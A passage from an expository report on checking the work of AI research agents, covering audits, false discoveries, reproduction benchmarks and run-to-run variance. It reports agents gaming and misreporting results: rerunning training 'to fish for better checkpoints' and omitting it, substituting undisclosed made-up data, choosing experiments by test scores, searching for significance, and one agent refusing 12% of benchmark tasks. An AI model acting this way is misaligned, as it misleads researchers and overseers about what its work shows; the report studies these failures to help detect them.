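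### The Kosmos audit

A file search can't show whether a sentence interprets a result correctly. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had human experts check for this in reports by Kosmos, an agent built by the company Edison Scientific. The agent analyses a dataset and reads papers for up to 12 hours, then writes reports in which every statement cites either code or a publication.

The team took 102 statements from three reports that it considered representative and asked scientists to grade them. The graders did not see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They redid the analysis or searched the literature themselves, and marked each statement as supported or refuted. They judged 79.4% to be accurate. The counts below follow from the published percentages:

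| Basis of the statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Published literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Redoing the work is a strong test of whether a statement is true, but it doesn't check whether the cited code supports the statement. Also, when graders first answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite answer. Ordinary readers don't get that help, so the audit may overstate how reliable the reports are as written.

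There were only 19 interpretive statements, so the true accuracy for that type could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four fifths. Still, the low score fits the graders' comment that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong. In a study of cooled mouse brains, for example, its measurements of chemical changes matched the original researchers' almost exactly, but it also ruled out the possibility that the brains were making more of certain molecules from scratch. The data couldn't support that conclusion because they showed only the amounts at a single moment, not how fast the brains were making the molecules.

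Each discovery account from Kosmos contains about 25 claims. If the audited statements are typical, about five of those claims would be wrong, and it would take an expert to find them.

### Whether agents change their minds

Overclaiming can start during the research, if an agent ignores a result that contradicts its hypothesis. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, looked for this in agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. They ran the agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. In one task, the agent had to identify unknown metal ions in a simulated solution by adding chemicals and watching for colour changes or solid deposits.

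For a sample of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the steps in the agents' written reasoning where they proposed a hypothesis, tested it, received evidence or updated a belief. Agents ignored evidence they had gathered in 68% of these runs and never updated a belief in 71%. They revised a belief because of contrary evidence in 26%, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in only 7%.

Some of these figures are less worrying than they sound, because an agent has no reason to change its hypothesis if the first one is right or if it is just following a procedure. Agents ignored evidence most often in procedural tasks (82% of runs). The 60% rate in hypothesis-testing tasks is more worrying, because success there depends on using the evidence. The labels seem fairly reliable, matching human labels 95.7% of the time on 25 runs, but written reasoning may omit things that influenced the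 model. All three models are well behind those of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to current agents.

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the way these agents work can't justify the knowledge they produce. That is reasonable if the agent's own reasoning is the only evidence, but a formal proof or an independent experiment can justify a result however the agent reached it. The study still gives auditors a reason to read the full logs. An agent that ignores a contrary result may leave it out of the paper, and checking the reported numbers won't reveal the omission.

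## Data leakage, selective reporting and false discoveries

A paper's conclusion can be false even if every number in the paper is accurate and traceable. Suppose an agent trains a network 20 times with different random seeds and reports the highest test score as evidence that its new training method works. The score is in the log, the code matches the description, and anyone who reruns that seed gets the same number. But the paper leaves out the other 19 runs, which would have shown that the method made no difference.

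### How many positive findings are true

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least that extreme when there is no real effect, so 5% of tests of false hypotheses come out positive by chance. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real effect.

Suppose an agent tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 5% are true, and each test has 80% power. It will detect 40 of the 50 true effects. It will also get about 48 positive results from the 950 false hypotheses (950 × 0.05 = 47.5). Only 46% of its positive findings are true, although it ran every test correctly. In general:

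share of positives that are true = (prior × power) ÷ (prior × power + (1 − prior) × significance level)

The prior is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. If the agent proposes ideas more freely and only 1% are true, the same tests produce eight true findings and about 50 false ones, so the share of findings that are true falls to 14%. In the original example, lowering the significance level to 0.5% would leave only about five false positives. But unless the experiments also got larger, power would drop to about 50%, and the agent would miss about 25 of the 50 true effects instead of ten.

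### The best of many attempts

This calculation assumes that the agent tests each hypothesis once and reports every result. If it runs 20 independent tests of hypotheses that are all false, its chance of at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Picking the best of several noisy scores has a similar effect, even when all the runs are equally good:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one false positive | How far the best score exceeds the average, in standard deviations |
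|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.5 |

The last column assumes that scores follow a bell curve. If a method averages 70 points with a standard deviation of 2, the best of 20 runs will score about 73.7, which could easily pass for an improvement.

Agents have done this knowingly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or could search the web.

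When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model that happened to score well). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's omitted them.

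Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training considerably. When the researchers compared methods after similar amounts of training time and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's work, the figure fell to 15%. Slower training therefore accounts for some of the drop, so the reruns can't explain all of it. InnovationEval has so far compared agents against only one paper, so the 15% is weak evidence of how they would do on other research problems.

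A small test set can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes an agent that was choosing training data to make a model better at following instructions. The untrained model scored 0.473 on the full test of 541 prompts. One trained version scored 0.52 on a sample of 50 prompts, but the standard error was 0.07, larger than the apparent gain. The agent switched to the full test, which cut the standard error to 0.021, and found that its training had made the model worse.

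### Four failure modes in controlled experiments

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, for four faults: choosing convenient benchmarks, leaking test data into training, misusing metrics, and selecting results after seeing the test scores. They invented a task that no model could have memorised, in which a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of coloured shapes. A rule might require, for example, exactly three triangles and a red symbol in fourth place.

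In a test of benchmark choice, each system was asked to pick four of 20 datasets with random names. The datasets ranged from easy to extremely hard, and each was listed with the best score so far, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice, whatever the order. The AI Scientist-v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth when it could see the earlier scores, compared with 18% when it couldn't. It chose before running any experiments, so it wasn't picking datasets on which its own method had done well, but a paper based on those choices would still provide little evidence about harder problems.

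To test for leakage, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so a program without access to those labels could score only about 80% or 70%. Neither system peeked at the test data. But The AI Scientist-v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs, because it had replaced the dataset with a subset or with made-up data. Made-up data seems the more likely explanation for the perfect scores, since a subset would normally contain wrong labels too. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed them.

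The test for metric misuse gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to strings with many different shapes, and the other to strings with many different colours. The researchers placed the wrong labels so that one measure would score higher than the other. Agent Laboratory did not favour the higher-scoring measure. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, the system reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten where it scored lower. The AI Scientist-v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used substitutes such as training loss.

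The clearest fault was selection after the fact, meaning that the systems sometimes used test scores to choose the best experiment. Machine-learning researchers normally compare versions of a program on validation data and save the test data for one final check. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and asked which was best. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation scores had the best test score, and asked again. The AI Scientist-v2 never picked that experiment before the reversal but picked it 49% of the time after. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1% to 10%.

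Both systems ran on models that are now old, so these rates don't describe current agents. But the selection fault comes from the harness, which shows test scores to the component that picks the best experiment. A more capable model might still use those scores, and hiding them would remove the problem.

### What an auditor can see

Luo and colleagues also tested whether an AI judge could detect the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 examples, half of them faulty, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They gave the judge either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code.

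| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code too |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The judge did little better than guessing when it had only the paper. Adding logs and code helped it detect every type of fault, though the test may have made some faults unusually easy to find. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' real output, so the researchers inserted them by hand.

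A judge with 74% accuracy can also give mostly false warnings when faults are rare. Given logs and code, the judge caught 78% of faulty projects but wrongly flagged 30% of sound ones. If one project in ten had a particular fault, only about 22% of the judge's warnings would be correct, for the same reason that most positive findings are false when few hypotheses are true. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from 2025, and a newer one would probably do better. For now, it makes sense to treat a warning as a reason to read the logs, not as proof of a fault.

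### Agents that search for significance

Several studies from 2026 examine what agents do when asked for a positive result. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A test of a hypothesis chosen in advance would be significant 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 88% of the time. The highest rate among the four was 98%.

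If an agent found positive results for 54% of the false hypotheses in the earlier example, it would produce 513 false findings. Even if it also detected all 50 true effects, less than 9% of its positive findings would be true.

The agents sometimes tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run, but this did not solve the problem, because which analyses they counted also depended on the data. An agent might look at a chart of 50 variables, formally test the three that stand out, and correct for three tests instead of 50.

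Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that takes advantage of the fact that, unlike a human researcher, an agent can start again with no memory of what it found:

1. The agent finishes its analysis, and the researcher saves its code.
2. The researcher runs that code on many random subsamples of the data and notes which ones give a p-value at least as favourable as the original.
3. The researcher resets the agent, gives it the subsamples with the original instructions, and records how often it picks the same analysis.
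4. The rate at which it picks that analysis on favourable subsamples, divided by the rate overall, gives a multiplier, λ.

By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when it was significant, even though it had tried to limit its search. With λ = 2.42, a reported p-value of 0.03 would become 0.07. An agent that always picks the same analysis, as Claude Sonnet 5.5 did on data from a well-known minimum wage study, has a λ of 1 and needs no correction.

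In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to 5%. It requires many extra agent runs, and it works only if the agent's selection behaviour is stable and the instructions don't depend on the data. If a person reads the first result and asks the agent to try again, replaying the agent can't account for that person's choices.

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users. Some staff asked whether the result was significant in any seven-day period. In some sessions, the agent suggested dropping days with unfavourable readings. The team now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time windows, exclusions added afterwards, and tests extended after someone has seen the results.

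An agent can also reach the desired conclusion without changing its estimates much. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), researchers told two agents to choose the defensible analysis whose result was closest to a given hypothesis. One agent's overall verdict flipped, even though the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicted, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be chance. The other agent's estimates hardly changed, but it loosened its rule for declaring support. In five of 20 runs, compared with one of 20 before, it counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two coefficients was significant. The numbers in such a report can all be correct while the rule for interpreting them is biased.

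Reviewers may not notice when an agent's choice of analysis favours a particular conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), researchers gave agents the same data and question but different personas, each with its own beliefs. The agents often reached opposite conclusions that matched their personas' beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had already analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between the estimates of ideologically opposed teams. Yet 86% of the agents' reports passed an AI review of their methods, and 78% passed review by a majority of human experts. A single report can look sound because it doesn't show what other reasonable analyses would have found. The researchers therefore suggest having agents run many plausible analyses and reporting where the chosen result falls among them.

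Agents don't always look for the most flattering result. Before the shadow evaluations in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, seven of 11 collaborators expected the agents to cherry-pick or search for significance, but the agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. However, David Africa, who reviewed the persona paper, wrote that its results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", according to the trade publication R&D World. Both accounts can be true because the researchers were looking for hidden or misrepresented experiments, and an agent can make choices after seeing the data without hiding anything.

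### Fixed plans, held-back data and shuffled labels

The simplest protection is to fix the hypothesis and the analysis before the agent sees the data. This stops the agent from choosing an analysis because of its result, but also from following up anything unexpected. Someone also has to check that the agent followed the plan. In run 018 of *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, for example, the agent wrote a sensible rule in advance and then didn't apply it.

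A compromise is to let the agent explore half of the data freely and test its best idea once on the other half. The smaller sample reduces statistical power, so a test with 80% power on the full data has only about 51% on half of it.

Machine-learning researchers can hold back test data in the same way, but the data no longer gives a fair test if the agent gets a score after each attempt. After 20 attempts, the best test score is inflated because it was picked for being the highest. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents improved a program using one year's data, and the gains shrank by two thirds when the researchers tried the improved programs on a later year. Some of that drop may reflect real differences between the years rather than inflated scores. The highest scores also came disproportionately from runs in which the agent broke the task's rules, so the researchers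 recommend auditing runs before ranking them.

Negative controls are tests that should find nothing. A common one shuffles the labels, which breaks any link between the data and the answer, and repeats the whole analysis. Suppose an agent uses all the patients in a study to choose the 20 genes most closely linked to a disease before splitting the patients into training and test groups. With shuffled labels, its program should be right half the time, assuming that half the patients are ill. If it does clearly better, choosing the genes has leaked information about the test patients.

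Shuffling the labels takes at least one more full run and doesn't catch every leak. It could miss the overlap between training and test data in The AI Scientist's workshop paper, because an example that appears in both sets may get a different random label in each. Comparing the two sets directly would find the duplicates. A full log of attempts lets an auditor count the runs that a paper omits, but the log has to record abandoned attempts as well as successful ones, and reading it takes time.

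### Testing repeatedly with a fixed error rate

Agents often need several tests of one hypothesis, and can't always plan them all in advance. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that allows this while limiting false positives. One agent proposes a test after seeing the names and descriptions of the available data but not the values. A language model checks that the test is relevant, and another agent runs it and calculates a p-value, p. POPPER then converts p into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect:

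e = κ × p^(κ − 1), where κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1

POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests. If there is no effect, the running product has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10, even if the agent checks it after each test to decide whether to continue. It can therefore stop and declare a finding when the product reaches 10, with a false-positive rate of at most 10%. A 5% limit would require a product of 20.

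In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling molecule in the immune system. The published figures match κ = 0.5, which makes the e-value 0.5 ÷ √p:

| What POPPER tested | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Variants that affect the gene's activity | no result | 0.5 (implied by the final product) | 1.3 |
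| Rare variants linked to immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

An agent that left out the two unsuccessful tests would have reported a product of about 123, four times the correct value. POPPER includes both tests, and the product still exceeds 10.

The 10% limit holds only if every test checks something that follows from the hypothesis, the agent chooses each test without seeing the data that test will use, and the decision to stop testing depends only on the evidence so far. Huang and colleagues tested this limit by shuffling the columns of their datasets, so that every positive finding would be false. POPPER's false-positive rates on three sets of hypotheses were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%. When they replaced the e-values with Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, the rates were 31.1%, 26.4% and 17.3%.

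The tradeoff was lower power. POPPER confirmed 58% of the true hypotheses about interleukin-2, compared with 80% for Fisher's method. The shuffled data may also have been easier than real data, because shuffling removes every relationship, including the misleading ones. In real data, two genes can be active together although neither regulates the other. A test that mistakes this correlation for regulation could produce a false finding that would not appear when the test is run on shuffled data.

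The error rate also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model than the Claude Sonnet 3.5 used in the main tests, POPPER reported false findings in 78% of the shuffled interleukin-2 cases. The formula can't correct for p-values that an agent calculates or interprets wrongly, so anyone who changes the model in such a system needs to repeat the shuffled test.

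## Reproducing results and repeating runs

Another way to catch a false finding is to repeat the work. An agent can redo a published study, outsiders can redo an agent's study, or evaluators can rerun an agent with the same instructions to see how much its result depends on chance. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others, so evaluators measure them separately.

### Running the original code

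Reproduction is easiest when the original code and data are available. Siegel and colleagues built *CORE-Bench* (2024) from 90 papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences, using only papers whose code was known to run. At the hardest level, the agent receives the code, data and a README file. It must install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output, such as which study group had the highest median on some measurement.

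In 2024 the team's own agent scored 60% at the easiest level, which only requires interpreting existing results. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 had reached 51% at the hardest level by August 2025. The next jump came largely from changing the harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own harness, and 78% in Claude Code, according to the leaderboard's pages on *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and *Claude Code*. After the leaderboard's team corrected some grading errors by hand, Sayash Kapoor announced on December 3, 2025 that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

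Evaluators usually retire a test once agents score close to the maximum. For *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the agents' logs instead. They found 15 errors in the tasks, such as wrong reference answers, and 20 tasks with shortcuts. In some of these, an agent could read the answer from a file left over from the original study without reproducing anything. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems.

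The corrected version has 39 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them, and several other agents missed only one. On 19 further tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, 12 versions of OpenAI's Codex agent scored between 84% and 100%. Agents can therefore run released code reliably, at least when someone has already confirmed that the code works.

Scores still depend on the harness. GPT-5.4 solved 95% of the corrected tasks in Codex but only 51% in CORE-Agent. In one CORE-Agent run, broken links left the data folder empty. The agent searched the web for the paper's results instead of repairing the links, and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. If it had found the right number in that search, a test that checks only the final answer would have accepted it.

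Agents also judged their own success poorly. When Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each, the agents passed 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%. Their confidence distinguished correct answers from wrong ones no better than guessing, so users couldn't rely on it to decide which answers to check.

Agents still save people time. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers over 50 sessions, using an agent in 25 of them. Sessions without an agent took 2.1 times as long, and this probably understates the benefit because five of those sessions reached the three-hour limit. The agent needed no help in 19 of its sessions. But the researchers had no verified answers for these papers, so the experiment measured speed rather than correctness.

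### Rebuilding a study from the paper

Reproduction is harder when the agent has to write the code itself. In PaperBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, agents tried to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from the papers' descriptions, and an AI judge checked their work against 8,316 small requirements. The best agent at launch scored 21%.

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to other sciences. Each of its 93 tasks centres on one claim from a published paper, and the tasks cover 12 areas, including antenna design, optics, chemistry and robotics. The agent has to use the field's own software. For an antenna paper, it might build the antenna in an electromagnetic simulator and show that the antenna has the reported properties. The agent receives the paper and a description of the required evidence, but not the grading criteria or the experts'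 solution. It has between 4 and 72 hours to complete the task.

The evaluators check each submission by clean replay, which means rerunning it from scratch in a fresh environment and grading only what the rerun produces:

1. The agent submits all its code, with one script that runs everything.
2. The evaluator deletes the results the agent generated, resets the computing environment and restores only the submitted package.
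3. The evaluator runs the script without internet access, within fixed limits on time and memory. The script can't reach the reference solution.
4. The evaluator records whether the script finished, how long it took and exactly which code ran, without relying on the agent's report.
5. The evaluator locks the new output files so that nothing can alter them.
6. Programs check properties such as units and numerical tolerances. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as an AI judge, assesses criteria that require scientific interpretation. The agent's report can point the judge to evidence but can't replace it.

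If an agent copies the paper's number into a results file, the evaluator deletes that file before the replay. A script could still print the copied number during the replay, so the criteria also require the raw output behind each value and the analysis that produced it. These checks take a lot of computing time. For the 12 published tasks, the limit for replay and grading ranges from 5 to 73 hours per submission.

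A typical task has 38 criteria. If sᵢ is the score on criterion i, between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is its weight, the task score is:

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where the weights add up to 1

The criteria cover modelling (whether the agent set up the right experiment), execution (whether the simulation ran properly) and validation (whether the results, correctly analysed, support the claim). Suppose modelling carries 20% of the weight, execution 15% and validation 65%. An agent with full marks for the first two but half marks for validation would score 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.675. A full reproduction requires a score above 0.9, so this agent would need about 85% on validation. The published averages suggest that validation carries roughly this much weight.

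Wu and colleagues tested ten agents. These are the results for six of them, with the average for all ten:

| Model | Average score | Fully reproduced | Modelling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 14.0% | 72.7% | 69.4% | 52.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.2% | 12.9% | 71.0% | 69.9% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% | 9.7% | 69.9% | 71.2% | 45.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.5% | 7.5% | 67.0% | 67.2% | 47.8% |
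| Kimi K3 | 49.2% | 7.5% | 62.4% | 60.7% | 42.3% |
| HY3 | 27.5% | 2.2% | 36.8% | 40.6% | 19.7% |
| Average of all ten | 49.3% | 8.6% | 62.7% | 61.8% | 42.9% |

GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced 13 of the 93 claims, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any agent. These tasks were solvable, because an expert had already written a working solution for each one and rerun it from a clean start. Two other experts had then reviewed each task.

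Validation was the weakest stage for every agent. Even among the 304 submissions that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 53 counted as full reproductions. One task concerned a component that should pass light into a chip equally well whatever the light's polarisation. GPT-6 Astra earned full marks for execution because its simulations all ran, but one gave a coupling of only 0.047 for one polarisation. The agent scored 42% on validation, and a test that checked only whether the code ran would have missed the problem.

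The ranking at the top is less certain than the overall pattern. The AI judge was also one of the tested models and may favour itself or other OpenAI models, although the automatic checks limit how much its judgement can affect the scores. Fable 5.1 refused 12% of the tasks, so its score includes Opus 5's results on those. Averages by field are based on few tasks. For example, the agents' 84% score in computational materials science comes from only four.

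### Replicating a finding with new data

Replication also requires finding or collecting new data. *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. Human teams had already tried to replicate each claim for SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The teams had decided in advance what would count as success, such as a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

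The agent works in three stages:

1. It extracts the details of the original study from the paper and searches the web for new data.
2. It writes down a plan and runs the analysis. In the easier version it has code to work from, and in the harder version it writes its own.
3. It compares the result with the criteria for success and decides whether the claim replicated.

Across all the claims, the agent can earn credit at 3,128 checkpoints. It receives suitable data for the analysis even if its search failed, so a bad search doesn't ruin its later scores. This helps locate failures, but a good score on the analysis doesn't show that the agent could have completed the replication alone.

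Agents designed and ran the analyses well but struggled to find new data. The models tested were GPT-5 and older, so current agents may search better. But for about half of the claims, the human teams had collected their data by running new experiments, which a web search cannot replace. Translating code from languages such as R into Python made it fail less often but sometimes changed the results.

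### When the original is wrong

CORE-Bench and PaperBenchX include only results that someone has already reproduced, so an agent loses no points by assuming that every paper is right. A journal editor would want an agent to identify papers whose results can't be reproduced, and there may be many. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI research systems (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), cites an attempt to reproduce 18 published studies of language models, in which none of the studies with usable code reproduced fully.

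ReplicatorBench is more useful here because only about half of its claims replicated, so an agent that always answered "yes" would be wrong about the other half. But the test can't show whether the original claims are true, because a replication can miss a real effect. The evaluators also supply the data, so agreement with the human team mainly shows that the agent analysed it in a similar way.

When an agent fails to reproduce a result, either the agent or the paper may be at fault. Suppose 20% of papers contain results that nobody could reproduce. GPT-6 Astra fully reproduced only 14% of the PaperBenchX claims, all of which were reproducible. If it failed on a new paper of the same kind, the chance that the paper was at fault would be:

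0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.86) = 23%

The agent's failure hardly changes the original 20% estimate. If the agent could reproduce 95% of sound results, as the best agents can when they have the original code, its failure would raise the estimate to 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 83%. Both calculations assume that an agent never appears to reproduce an unsound result. For now, an agent's failure is a reasonable warning about a paper if the agent was trying to run released code, but very weak evidence if it was trying to rebuild a simulation from the text.

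### What the makers of agents release

Outsiders who want to reproduce an agent's results need the code and a record of the run. Ding and colleagues examined 24 AI research systems and found that code was public for 20 (83%), but the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run were public for only nine (38%). They call this shortage of checkable evidence the "verification gap".

A seed sets the random numbers in an experiment. It can make the experiment's code repeatable, but it usually can't make an agent repeat its decisions, especially if the agent uses a hosted model that its provider can change. The survey therefore recommends keeping a full trace that includes the seed, prompts, model, tool calls and tool outputs. An outsider can use the trace to see why the agent chose one analysis over another, even if a new run would choose differently.

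The survey turns its findings into a checklist for anyone reporting on such a system:

| What to report | Minimum evidence | Share of the 24 systems |
|---|---|---|
| Where people intervened | A list of the points | 88% |
| Code | A repository that runs | 83% |
| How the result was selected | The number of attempts and the selection rule | 67% |
| Seeds or traces | Enough material to rerun the work | 38% |
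| How novelty was checked | The method, with a sample checked | 38% |
| Baselines | Their source and how much tuning they received | not measured |
| Independence of the reviewer | An evaluator separate from the system that did the work | not measured |
| Hypotheses | A time-stamped plan | not measured |

The 83% figure measures only whether code was available, because Ding and colleagues didn't test whether it ran. Shen and colleagues checked agent-written repositories and found that only about a third reproduced the reported numbers. Clean replay would be a stricter standard for published agent research than releasing code, because it tests whether the code regenerates the evidence.

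The survey's percentages are also uncertain. One person coded the systems from the full papers, and a second person coded ten of them from the abstracts alone. The two agreed 90% of the time on what each system had released, but only 60% on whether it disclosed how results were selected, 60% on its novelty check and 50% on its level of autonomy. Abstracts rarely mention such details, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether the full-text coding was right. The sample is also small, and nine out of 24 has a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 57%. The finding that more systems release code than traces is better supported than either exact percentage.

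### Why identical runs differ

A complete trace of one run doesn't show what the agent would do in the next. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two runs can diverge at an early decision. The experiments may add more randomness. Providers can also change the software behind a hosted model. A run that reaches its time limit may return nothing.

Reducing the randomness in a model's choice of words doesn't eliminate differences between runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* cites a study by Bjarnason and colleagues that ran six coding agents ten times each on 500 programming tasks. An agent's overall score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores still varied noticeably when the researchers set the models to pick the most likely next word.

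The experiment in *Identical Runs, Different Results* looks at a single task in more depth. Agents had to improve a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score, AUC, is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, so guessing scores 0.5. The original program scored 0.715. The researchers ran six pairings of a harness with a model 52 times each, and compared the sources of variation among runs that followed the rules:

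| Source of variation | Typical size in AUC |
|---|---|
| Retraining the same submitted program | 0.0002 |
| Sampling error from testing on a million flights | 0.0005 |
| Repeating the agent's run (standard deviation) | 0.0107 |
| Range of the six pairings' average scores | 0.0095 |

Almost all the variation between repeated runs came from agents writing different programs. This variation was as large as the differences between pairings of harness and model, so comparisons based on only a few runs were unreliable. When the researchers compared two harnesses running the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker harness had the higher average 28% to 44% of the time.

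### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference an evaluator wants to detect. Let s be the standard deviation between runs and g the true gap between two agents. With n runs of each agent, the standard error of the difference between their averages is s × √(2/n). To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the gap has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the power. Solving for n gives:

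n = 2 × 2.8² × s² ÷ g² ≈ 16 × s² ÷ g²

In the flight-delay experiment, switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 raised the average score by 0.0091. With a standard deviation of 0.0104, the number of runs needed for each model is 16 × (0.0104 ÷ 0.0091)² ≈ 21. Differences between harnesses were smaller, so they need more runs:

| Comparison | Gap in AUC | Runs needed of each |
|---|---|---|
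| The larger model against the smaller one | 0.0091 | about 21 |
| Two harnesses on the larger model | 0.0067 | about 39 |
| Two harnesses on the smaller model | 0.0039 | about 113 |

Halving the gap between two models quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. An evaluator who tried each model only once would see the smaller model win 28% of the time. Large effects are much easier to detect. In the main 312-run experiment, for example, every run that followed the rules improved on the original program.

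These counts are specific to one task. The gaps between harnesses were also the widest the researchers observed on each model, so the true gaps may be smaller and take even more runs to detect. The formula applies to averages. Reporting only each agent's best run would bring back the selection problem described in the previous section. Using many tasks helps because some of the random variation cancels out. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that, on the 500 programming tasks, about nine runs would detect a two-point improvement and about 36 a one-point improvement.

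Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, arrive at a much smaller number, about five runs. In their four tasks from astronomy and genomics, an agent has to choose and operate a specialist model, such as one that uses images to estimate how far a galaxy's light has shifted towards red. They varied the information in the instructions, how the agent reasoned, how firmly it was told to check its work, the time limit and the language model. They ran each of the 432 combinations five times on every task.

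In 42% of cases, an agent run five times with the same configuration finished some runs but not others. Among runs in which the agent made a serious attempt, differences between configurations accounted for 46% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration accounted for the other 54%.

That 46% is also the reliability of a single run, written ρ. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k runs is:

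reliability = kρ ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.46 and five runs, the reliability is 0.81, just above the common threshold of 0.8. This is an average across very different configurations, from agents given only a task description to agents given a full recipe. The amount of information changed scores by 1.5 to 1.9 run-to-run standard deviations. By the earlier sample-size formula, detecting an effect of that size takes about four to eight runs of each version. The time limit changed scores by only 0.14 to 0.26 standard deviations, which would take roughly 250 to 800 runs of each version to detect. Five runs are therefore enough to distinguish a well-informed agent from a poorly informed one, but not to rank two similar agents.

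The size of these effects also depends on the model. The main experiments used open-weight Qwen models, but when Wiedmann and colleagues repeated them with Claude Sonnet 5, the time limit had a larger effect than the information.

Consistent results can still be inaccurate. In one task, agents answered 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions and could use an older specialist model. The language models scored about 97% on their own, and the specialist model scored 67%. Agents used the specialist model in 99.8% of runs and averaged 69%.

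### Many agents with the same data

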